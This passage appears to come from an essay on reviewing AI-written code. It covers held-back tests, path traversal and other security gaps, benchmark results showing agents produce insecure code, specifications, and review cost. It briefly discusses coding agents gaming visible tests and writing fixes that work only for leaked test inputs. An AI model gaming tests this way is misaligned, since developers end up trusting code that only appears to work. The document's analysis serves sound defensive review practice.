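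The gap that the researchers describe as a measure of gaming has other possible causes. Combining features is harder than getting each one to work alone, so an agent that was not gaming the tests could also do worse on the held-back ones. All the agents in the main experiments could run the visible tests, so these results cannot show whether hiding those tests would have improved the code. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for gaming, also warns that a failed held-back test may only reflect gaps in the visible ones. The developer has found a defect in either case, but the failure alone does not show that the assistant cheated.

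She should put every requirement in the specification and hold back only test examples. If she leaves out the rule about negative amounts and then tests it, a failure may only show that she did not tell the assistant what she wanted. A failure on a hidden test of minus 50 shows that the assistant did not follow the rule if the specification states it. *SpecBench* uses the same principle, since its specifications require everything that the held-back tests check.

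Held-back tests have to cover something the visible tests do not. In the data-table experiment, more tests of the same demonstration page would probably have passed too. The researchers found the missing library parts by examining the code. They then disabled some parts and saw that the tests still passed, which confirmed that those parts were unused. A developer who wants a reusable library could instead hold back a small program that uses the library without the demonstration page.

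A held-back test is a weaker check once the assistant has seen its inputs. If the test with a balance of 20 fails and the developer reports the exact inputs, the assistant can write a fix that works only for those inputs. She can instead point to the rule that the code breaks, or write a new test to hold back, perhaps with a balance of 70 and an amount of 90, before she asks for the repair.

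## Which defects prior tests and specifications catch and miss

A developer can hold back only the tests she has thought to write. The fourth premise of the case for writing expectations first is that reviewers can state their expectations correctly and completely enough, but completeness is especially hard to achieve for security.

A test shows what a program does with one input, and the developer assumes that it will handle similar inputs similarly. This works fairly well for ordinary features. If withdrawals of 30 and 100 go through, one of 57 probably will too. Security requirements are harder to test this way because they state what must never happen. However many harmless requests the developer tests, someone may still be able to read another customer's statement. An attacker needs only one input that works, and it may be one that ordinary customers never type.

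Writing more ordinary tests does not solve this problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The model fixed a problem with corrupt archives and wrote 33 checks of its own, but none of them tried a malicious archive. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it would create any kind of object named in an uploaded file, including one that writes files on the server.

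### A file from the user's folder

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a function that returns a text file from a user's folder. The assistant writes this:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def read_user_file(folder, name):
    return (Path(folder) / name).read_text()
```

Anna's folder is `/data/anna`. The developer tests the function with a file in that folder, one in its `photos` subfolder and one that does not exist. The function correctly returns both existing files and reports an error for the missing one.

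In a file path, two dots mean the parent folder. If Anna asks for `../ben/notes.txt`, the path leads from `/data/anna` up to `/data` and then into Ben's folder, so the function returns Ben's notes. Security specialists call this defect **path traversal**.

A test written beforehand catches the defect only if the developer thought of a name that leaves the folder. Even then, the test covers just that name. If it requires the function to refuse `../ben/notes.txt`, the assistant can pass it by refusing every name that starts with `../`. Other names would still reach Ben's notes:

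- `photos/../../ben/notes.txt` goes down one folder before it goes up two.
- `/data/ben/notes.txt` is a complete path, so Python ignores Anna's folder when it joins the two.
- `shortcut/notes.txt` works if `shortcut` is a link in Anna's folder that points to Ben's.

A general property covers all of these: the resolved path always lies inside the user's folder. The resolved path is the location the computer arrives at after following every parent step and link. This version of the function enforces the property:

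```python
def read_user_file(folder, name):
    root = Path(folder).resolve()
    target = (root / name).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(root):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return target.read_text()
```

The developer can state the property without knowing any of the tricks, but she has to realize that the function could reach files outside the folder. That possibility did not seem to occur to any of the six AI agents that Wu and colleagues tested on a similar task in their benchmark. The task came from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, and involved reading a file whose address a user supplies. Every agent wrote code that could read files outside the permitted folder. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its code, but only with files inside that folder.

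The property doesn't check whether the function received the right folder. If a website takes the folder's name from the request instead of from the login, Anna can ask for `notes.txt` in `/data/ben`. The function then reads a file inside the folder it received, so the property holds, but Anna still gets Ben's notes. To catch this, the developer needs an expectation about the whole website, such as "a user logged in as Anna never receives Ben's files."

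### Functional and security tests on the same code

Several benchmarks run separate functional and security tests on the same AI-written code. The share that passes the functional tests but fails the security tests measures how often the functional tests miss security defects.

In each of the 392 tasks in *BaxBench* (2025), a model writes the server side of a web application. According to *MACGen* (2026), the benchmark checks the application's functions by sending it requests, then runs expert-written exploits against it. An undated copy of the *BaxBench* website reports that about half of the correct solutions were insecure. The benchmark dates from early 2025, so this figure may not describe current models.

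*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that programmers of open-source Python projects first wrote insecurely and later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked agents to add it back from a description that did not mention the vulnerability. The agent that did best on the functional tests passed them on 57.0% of the tasks, but 79.3% of those passing solutions failed the security tests.

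The security company Endor Labs has run newer agents on tasks from SusVibes. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 37.4%. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 82.1% and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and puts Fable 5.1 slightly lower, at 36.9%, on both sets. These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because Endor Labs tells agents to follow security best practices, leaves out tasks with overly strict security tests, and does not count solutions it judges an agent to have remembered or looked up.

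The newest benchmark, from Wu and colleagues in October 2026, uses 150 real vulnerabilities. Each appears in three tasks, which ask for a missing function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The specifications describe only what the code should do and give no security guidance.

| Benchmark and agent | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets | Working code that failed security tests |
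|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes: SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs version: Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs version: GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Wu and colleagues: Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues: Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

For path traversal, the defect in the file function, the six agents in Wu and colleagues' study wrote working code in 88.0% of attempts, but working and secure code in only 23.1%. About three in four working solutions were therefore open to the attack.

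These shares do not apply to everyday code. Every task involves a feature that somebody had already written insecurely, and both research teams kept only tasks in which the original insecure code passed the functional tests, which excluded any vulnerability those tests would have caught. But the security tests check for only one known vulnerability per task, so code that passes them may have others. Some of Wu's colleagues work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helped write the tests and specifications and was also one of the six evaluated, coming third.

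An agent that avoids a vulnerability once may not avoid it again. Claude Fable 5 passed both sets of tests in all three versions of a task for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. Using several agents helps, but they often fail on the same tasks. At least one of the six agents produced a secure solution for 44% of the tasks, compared with about 76% if the agents had succeeded independently of one another.

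The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure, and worst on information exposure, where only one of 144 attempts was. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents include checks that are part of good coding, such as making sure a list is not empty, but miss unstated policies.

One of the information-exposure tasks came from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agents had to restore nine lines that hold settings, including a password. All six agents labelled the password like the settings around it, so syft would print it whenever it displayed its configuration. A reviewer who compares those lines with the neighbouring code will see a consistent style. If she has already written down that no password may appear in any output, she has a reason to ask where the settings go. Writing expectations down first may therefore help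 most with rules that the surrounding code does not reveal.

A security test can also be too closely tied to one version of the code. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests they took from an earlier collection because many searched the program's text instead of running it. Insecure code could sometimes pass these tests if it contained the right comment. A developer who writes tests before seeing the code is less likely to make this mistake because she does not know what the code's text will be.

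### Properties, contracts and proofs

A property covers every file name, but a property-based testing tool checks only the names it generates. Suppose it picks each character at random from the 95 printable ASCII characters. The chance that a name starts with `../` is one in 95³, or about one in 860,000, and the rest of the name would still have to match a real file. A test of a thousand names would almost certainly miss the defect.

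The developer can improve the odds by having the tool build each name from three pieces picked at random from `..`, `.`, `ben`, `photos` and `notes.txt`. On average, one name in 125 will then be `../ben/notes.txt`, and a thousand names will almost certainly include it. But she has to know that `..` belongs on the list. She also has to put `notes.txt` in Ben's folder, because otherwise the function reports a missing file and the test doesn't show that the function looked in the wrong folder.

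A contract that the program checks while it runs applies to every name a user sends, not just to generated names. The `if` statement in the repaired function is one such check, and it blocks the attack even if nobody has tested for it. But runtime checks generally reveal a fault only when something triggers it, and they take some computing time.

A proof can cover every permitted input before anyone uses the program, but the specification may be wrong, as it was with the withdrawal contract. Suppose the developer's contract requires the resolved path to begin with the text `/data/anna`. A proof tool could confirm that the code satisfies this for every name, yet Anna could still read `/data/annabel/notes.txt`, because that path also begins with `/data/anna`.

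Lahiri uses the term **intent formalization** for translating what a user means into checkable specifications. He considers validating these specifications the main bottleneck, because only the user can settle whether they are right. In one of his examples, a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The function could keep one copy of the 2 and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or remove both copies and return [1, 3, 4].

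Lahiri recommends testing specifications before any code exists, using inputs whose correct outputs the user knows. A specification is **sound** if it accepts correct behaviour and **complete** if it rejects incorrect behaviour. To estimate completeness, a program alters the correct outputs and measures the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

For the file function, suppose Anna asks for `notes.txt` and the three changed outputs are Ben's notes, an empty text and a refusal. A specification that merely forbids text from outside the folder rejects only Ben's notes, so it catches one wrong output in three. If the developer adds that the function must return the full text of any file inside the folder, the specification rejects all three, provided Anna's file is not empty. This method still depends on the examples, and it will not reveal that a rule about links is missing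 if none of them contains a link to another folder.

According to Lahiri, automated checks of this kind found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones that people had missed. He also cites research in which language models turned prose descriptions into conditions that a function's results must satisfy. These conditions are useful as an extra check, but they caught only one in eight real bugs from a collection drawn from large Java projects, including some that an older automatic tool had missed.

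Formal specifications have gone furthest where a detailed written standard already exists. The 3DGen system turned such standards into formal specifications for 20 network data formats and produced code that provably meets them. Lahiri acknowledges that most current results come from small, self-contained functions, and that specifications are harder to write for programs that change stored data or do several things at once. For most pull requests, a developer will probably have to rely on tests, a few general properties and her own reading of the code.

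### What to read after the tests pass

Some defects do not change a function's result. In one SusVibes task, an agent rewrote the password-checking function in Django, a web framework. The secure version does a slow calculation even when an account has no usable password, so that failed logins take about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately for such accounts. Zhao and colleagues explain that an attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames exist. A list of inputs and expected results cannot express this timing requirement. A test could measure the time or count the calculations, but only if the developer had thought of the problem.

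*Unrequested behaviour* can also get past tests. Suppose the assistant's file function copies the text of every file to a log that all employees can read. It still returns the right files and refuses the right names. The developer could test that this log stays empty, but she cannot test for everything else the function should not do. She can notice an extra action by reading the code, even if she did not think to forbid it.

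*Design* affects later changes more than current results. The function behaves the same whether the folder check is shared or copied into ten functions, but a developer who later corrects the copies may miss one.

*Maintainability* includes clear names, simple structure and accurate comments. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, widely used benchmarks for correct code, including SWE-bench, have no built-in way to judge such qualities. Researchers have created separate benchmarks for maintainability. A reviewer should still read the code for maintainability when the tests pass, especially since developers who read the tests first in Spadini and colleagues' experiment found fewer maintainability issues in the production code.

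*New dependencies* are outside packages that a change adds to the project. If the assistant adds a package for handling file paths, the tests may show that it works today, but not whether anyone still maintains it, whether its licence is acceptable or whether the project already has code that does the same job. A program can list new packages, but a person has to decide whether the project should rely on them.

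### A written list of forbidden outcomes

These gaps do not mean that writing expectations first is useful only for tests. Before opening the code, the developer can also list outcomes she would not accept, including those that are hard to test. For the file function, her list might be:

- A user receives text from outside her own folder.
- The text of a file appears in a log or an error message.
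- Reading a file changes or deletes it.
- The change adds a package without a stated reason.
- The folder check exists in more than one place.

If she writes the list herself and records it, it is a prior commitment like any other. It also gives her specific things to look for. For the item about logs, for example, she can find every place where the code writes something and check whether a file's text could end up there.

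Specific items are probably more useful than a general instruction to look for security problems. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code without plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 to 17 percentage points for two other agents, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even then, the agents rarely considered which data to withhold.

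Naming the category of weakness may not be specific enough either. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent which category to avoid in each SusVibes task, the share of working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. A category such as "path traversal" still leaves the agent to work out what must not happen in the particular program. Their experiment used an older model and different tasks, so the two experiments do not show which kind of hint works better. Both tested agents writing code, and a person reading code may respond differently.

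A list may also draw attention away from problems not on it, as AI-written reviews seemed to do in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. The developer can reduce this risk by describing outcomes broadly. If she writes "the password must not appear in the error log", she may overlook syft's configuration display. The broader requirement "no password appears in any output" covers the display even if she doesn't know it exists.

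## Carrying out the review: steps, disagreements and cost

The fifth premise is that writing expectations first is worth the time it takes. No study appears to have measured this for AI-generated code, but a complete example of a small review shows what the time is spent on.

### Writing the list

An online shop has the requirement "orders over 50 ship free", and a developer gives it to an assistant. Before opening the code, the reviewer writes down what she expects in five cases:

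| Case | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 49.99 | Customer pays for shipping | Requirement |
| Order of 50 | Customer pays for shipping | Requirement |
| Order of 50.01 | Free shipping | Requirement |
| Empty order | Checkout rejects it | Sales manager |
| Order of 60, then a refund of 20 | Shipping stays free | Sales manager |

The requirement settles only the first three cases. For the other two, she has to ask the sales manager, who owns the requirement. If she asks before the assistant starts, its first draft can follow the answers. She can also write the list while the assistant works, which saves time but may require a second draft.

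Below the table, she lists outcomes she would not accept. Checkout must not show free shipping and then charge for it on the invoice, and the number 50 must not appear in more than one place in the program. She posts the list as a comment on the issue, which gives it a time stamp. Only then does she open the code:

```python
def ships_free(total):
    # Free shipping for orders of 50 or more
    return total >= 50
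```

The function gives the results she expected for 49.99 and 50.01, but it treats 50 as free. The empty order and the refund depend on other parts of the program, so she has to test those through the checkout.

### Settling a mismatch

The comment in the code gives her no reason to think that the code is right. It describes a sensible rule, and the function follows it exactly, but the assistant wrote both and would probably have written the same comment if it had misread the requirement. An explanation from the assistant is useful only if it leads her to something she can check independently, such as an offer on the shop's delivery page.

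She goes back to the requirement instead. "Over 50" normally means more than 50, which supports her expectation. But people also use the phrase loosely, so she asks the sales manager what should happen at exactly 50.

If the sales manager wants customers who spend exactly 50 to pay for shipping, the code is wrong. The assistant changes `>=` to `>`, and the reviewer's line about 50 becomes a test that she has already seen fail. If he wants them to get free shipping, the code is right, and she corrects her list and the wording of the requirement. She keeps the old entry and adds a note: "50: changed from paid to free. Sales manager confirmed that the offer starts at 50."

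The note lets a colleague tell whether the reviewer changed an expectation because it was wrong or only because the code didn't match it. Over several months, the notes would also show how often she was wrong and how often the assistant was.

The same problem arises in larger projects. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification that requires a user's session to end after 30 minutes and a program that ends it after 60. The agent may have ignored the specification, or the team may have decided on 60 later and forgotten to update it. An automatic check can detect the difference, but someone who knows what the team decided has to say whether the specification or the program is wrong.

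### How often the code is at fault

Suppose the code is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no behaviours and the reviewer's expectations are wrong on 10%, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

- The code is wrong and she is right in 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, of cases.
- The code is right and she is wrong in 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%, of cases.

They therefore disagree on 14% of behaviours, and the code is at fault in 4.5 out of 14 disagreements, or about 32%. Across 1,000 behaviours, she would have 140 disagreements to settle. The result depends heavily on how she does it:

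| How she settles disagreements | Wrong behaviours left |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the code | 50 |
| Always changes the code to match her list | 100 |
| Checks each one with the requirement or its owner | 5 |

Keeping the code would be right in about two thirds of the disagreements, but it would leave every defect in place. Always following her list would repair 45 defects and introduce 95 new ones. The last row assumes that checking always gives the right answer. The 5 defects that remain are cases in which she and the code are both wrong, and there would be more of these if their errors were correlated. If checking gave the wrong answer one time in 20, 12 wrong behaviours would remain, still far fewer than with either of the other two methods.

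These error rates are invented, but a reviewer can easily be wrong on 10% of cases, since participants in the TiCoder study made mistakes about a list of four numbers. If she reduced her error rate to 2%, the code would be at fault in 72% of disagreements. Leaving out an expectation she is unsure of, or asking about it first, is therefore better than making the list longer.

Better code has the opposite effect. If the assistant were wrong on only 1% of behaviours and she were still wrong on 10%, the code would be at fault in about 8% of disagreements. She would get used to the code being right and might stop checking.

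### The price of each defect

Suppose, again as an invented example, that each expectation takes one minute to write and each disagreement takes five minutes to settle. With the original error rates, 1,000 expectations take 1,000 minutes to write and the 140 disagreements take another 700. This work exposes 45 defects, or one about every 38 minutes. If the code is wrong on only 1% of behaviours, each defect takes almost three hours to find. If she would have found half of the defects anyway by reading the code, the time spent per additional defect doubles.

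Whether 38 minutes is worth spending depends on the defect. Free shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros occasionally costs the shop a few euros, but a mistake that shows one customer another's address could cost much more.

Some of the time may be recovered later. Developers interviewed by Murphy-Hill suggested that they now spend more time working out what a change was meant to do. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 195 people gave some detail about how AI had changed their communication during review, and 74 of them mentioned missing intent or context. A list attached to the pull request would answer some of their questions. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves.

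### More changes to review

Ten minutes of writing per pull request adds up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The writing would have taken each developer 3.5 hours a month at the earlier rate and 7.4 hours at the later one. For comparison, *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites earlier research in which developers spent 10% to 20% of their working time on review, or about 16 to 32 hours in a 160-hour month.

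The median pull request at the company also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Kamalı and colleagues cite advice to review no more than 200 lines an hour, and at that speed 61 lines take about 18 minutes. Working through a ten-minute list would lengthen the review by more than half.

Reviewers at the company did not find the extra time. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, but approved roughly twice as many without comment afterwards. Automated reviews covered about 19% of pull requests before the increase and 84% afterwards. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. If the company had required a written list for every change, many reviewers would probably have treated it as a formality.

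The lighter review did no obvious harm, which weakens the case for adding steps to every review. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain. The results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but careful review may still have been worthwhile for the riskiest changes.

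### Is writing the specification now the main work?

Some developers would not count writing down expectations as extra work, because they see it as the main part of the job. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) treats the specification as the source of truth, and code as what tools generate from it or check against it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues found similar views when they interviewed 21 people who use specifications with coding agents. One described writing the code as "the easiest part right now". Another said that writing a specification made the goal clearer even to its author. Eight of the 21 had built tools for this way of working, so they had a reason to favour it.

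Others in the same study found it slow. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as prompting the agent directly and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not show that the code was any better. One interviewee complained that planning used 80% of the tokens.

Specifications also become outdated. Several interviewees described changing the code without updating the specification, and a Reddit user said "spec rot" is the complaint every such tool gets. In the 266 GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. This does not prove that the files were out of date, since some never needed changing and the count omits edits made before a file was moved.

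The complaint about form-filling is the most relevant to prior commitment. Agents drafted most of the specifications, and most users read them only in part or had another agent check them. Bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications in the GitHub projects. A team can therefore have a complete set of documents without anyone having decided what the program should do.

Most of these complaints concern long documents drafted by an agent. The shipping list has only five cases, and the reviewer wrote it herself. It also doesn't have to stay accurate for years, because the cases can become tests. If the shop later lowers the limit to 40, the test that checks for a shipping charge on an order of 49.99 will fail and somebody will have to update it, whereas a sentence in a document can stay wrong without anyone noticing. But the list still takes time, and a short list covers less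 than a long one.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a specification may help mainly because the developer works out her goals before handing over the task. If so, a short list might provide much of the benefit with far less effort. They propose testing this by comparing agents that receive a specification, agents whose developer wrote one but withheld it, and agents working without one. The evidence for the idea is weak so far. Most interviewees who set or checked the criteria for accepting a change, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem, but the study cannot show that these habits prevented defects.

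### When the requirement is unclear

Writing expectations first makes less sense when nobody knows yet what the program should do. Suppose the shop wants to suggest products that a customer might like. The reviewer's expectations would be little better than guesses. If 40% of them were wrong and the code were wrong on 5% of behaviours, she would disagree with the code 41% of the time, and the code would be wrong in only about 7% of those cases.

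Some of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. The reviewer could do the same, try the prototype's suggestions on a few customers' orders, and write her expectations once the shop has decided what it wants. The prototype will influence those expectations, which is partly why people build one in exploratory work. She can still rule out some outcomes at the start, such as suggesting a product the shop no longer sells or revealing what another customer bought.

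### Choosing which changes get a list

Because the damage from a defect varies so much, it makes sense to write lists only for changes where an error would do serious damage, such as those that affect payments, access to personal data or the deletion of records. If a quarter of the 44 monthly pull requests got a ten-minute list, the time spent writing lists would fall from 7.4 hours a month to just under two.

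Developers already decide whether to write a specification, but mostly by the size of the task. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, developers commonly skipped specifications for small tasks and bug fixes, and one said there was no time to write them during an urgent repair. Only some decided by risk, including one who thought the consequences of failure should determine how rigorous a specification is. Size is a poor guide to risk. The defect in the shipping function is a single character, and a similar mistake in a function that controls access could expose every customer's account.

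Reviewers do take the kind of change into account when they decide what to accept. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if it passed the automatic tests. The table shows how many answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
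| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The survey always asked about human-written changes first and worded the two questions differently, so the gaps between the columns may be exaggerated. The differences between the rows are much bigger and suggest that many reviewers would accept extra work for security-sensitive code but not for cleanup. A third of the people who proposed team rules wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database change. A list of expectations could be one such requirement.

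A rule that applies to every change may also cause delays. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal and colleagues propose that changes wait longer under a blanket review policy than under one that reserves human approval for important changes. They based this on practitioners' writing and have not tested it.

The team has to decide which changes need a list before the code arrives, because a reviewer who has seen the code can no longer write the list without its influence. He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. The issue will usually show whether a task involves money or personal data, but an agent may also change files nobody expected. In that case, a colleague who has not seen the code can still write the list.

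### Lists written in a hurry

No experiment appears to have tested whether writing expectations first still helps reviewers who are short of time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that in another setting, time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The implications for code review are unclear, since the harm from a wrong approval can range from none to a great deal. The book advises protecting such checkpoints from deadlines.

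Having the reviewer write her list alongside the issue, before the code exists, helps a little with this because nobody is waiting for a merge yet. Much of the pressure on reviewers comes from colleagues waiting to merge finished work. As one developer told Murphy-Hill, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Writing the list early does not help with an urgent repair, where the whole task is late from the start.

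A hurried reviewer may also satisfy the rule by writing something too vague to test the code against. "Shipping costs are correct" fits any version of the function, while "an order of 50 is charged for shipping" could conflict with the code. A team could therefore require each entry to name a case and its expected result.

The team could also check how often the lists disagree with the code. With the error rates used above, a list of five expectations would produce no disagreement 47% of the time, so the team can conclude little from one such review. Fifty expectations over ten reviews would all match the code only about once in 2,000 times. A reviewer with that record may be copying her answers from the code or choosing only easy cases, or she and the assistant may be more accurate than assumed. If she were wrong on 2% of cases and the code on 1%, all fifty would match about 22% of the time,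 so the team should look at her lists before drawing any conclusion.
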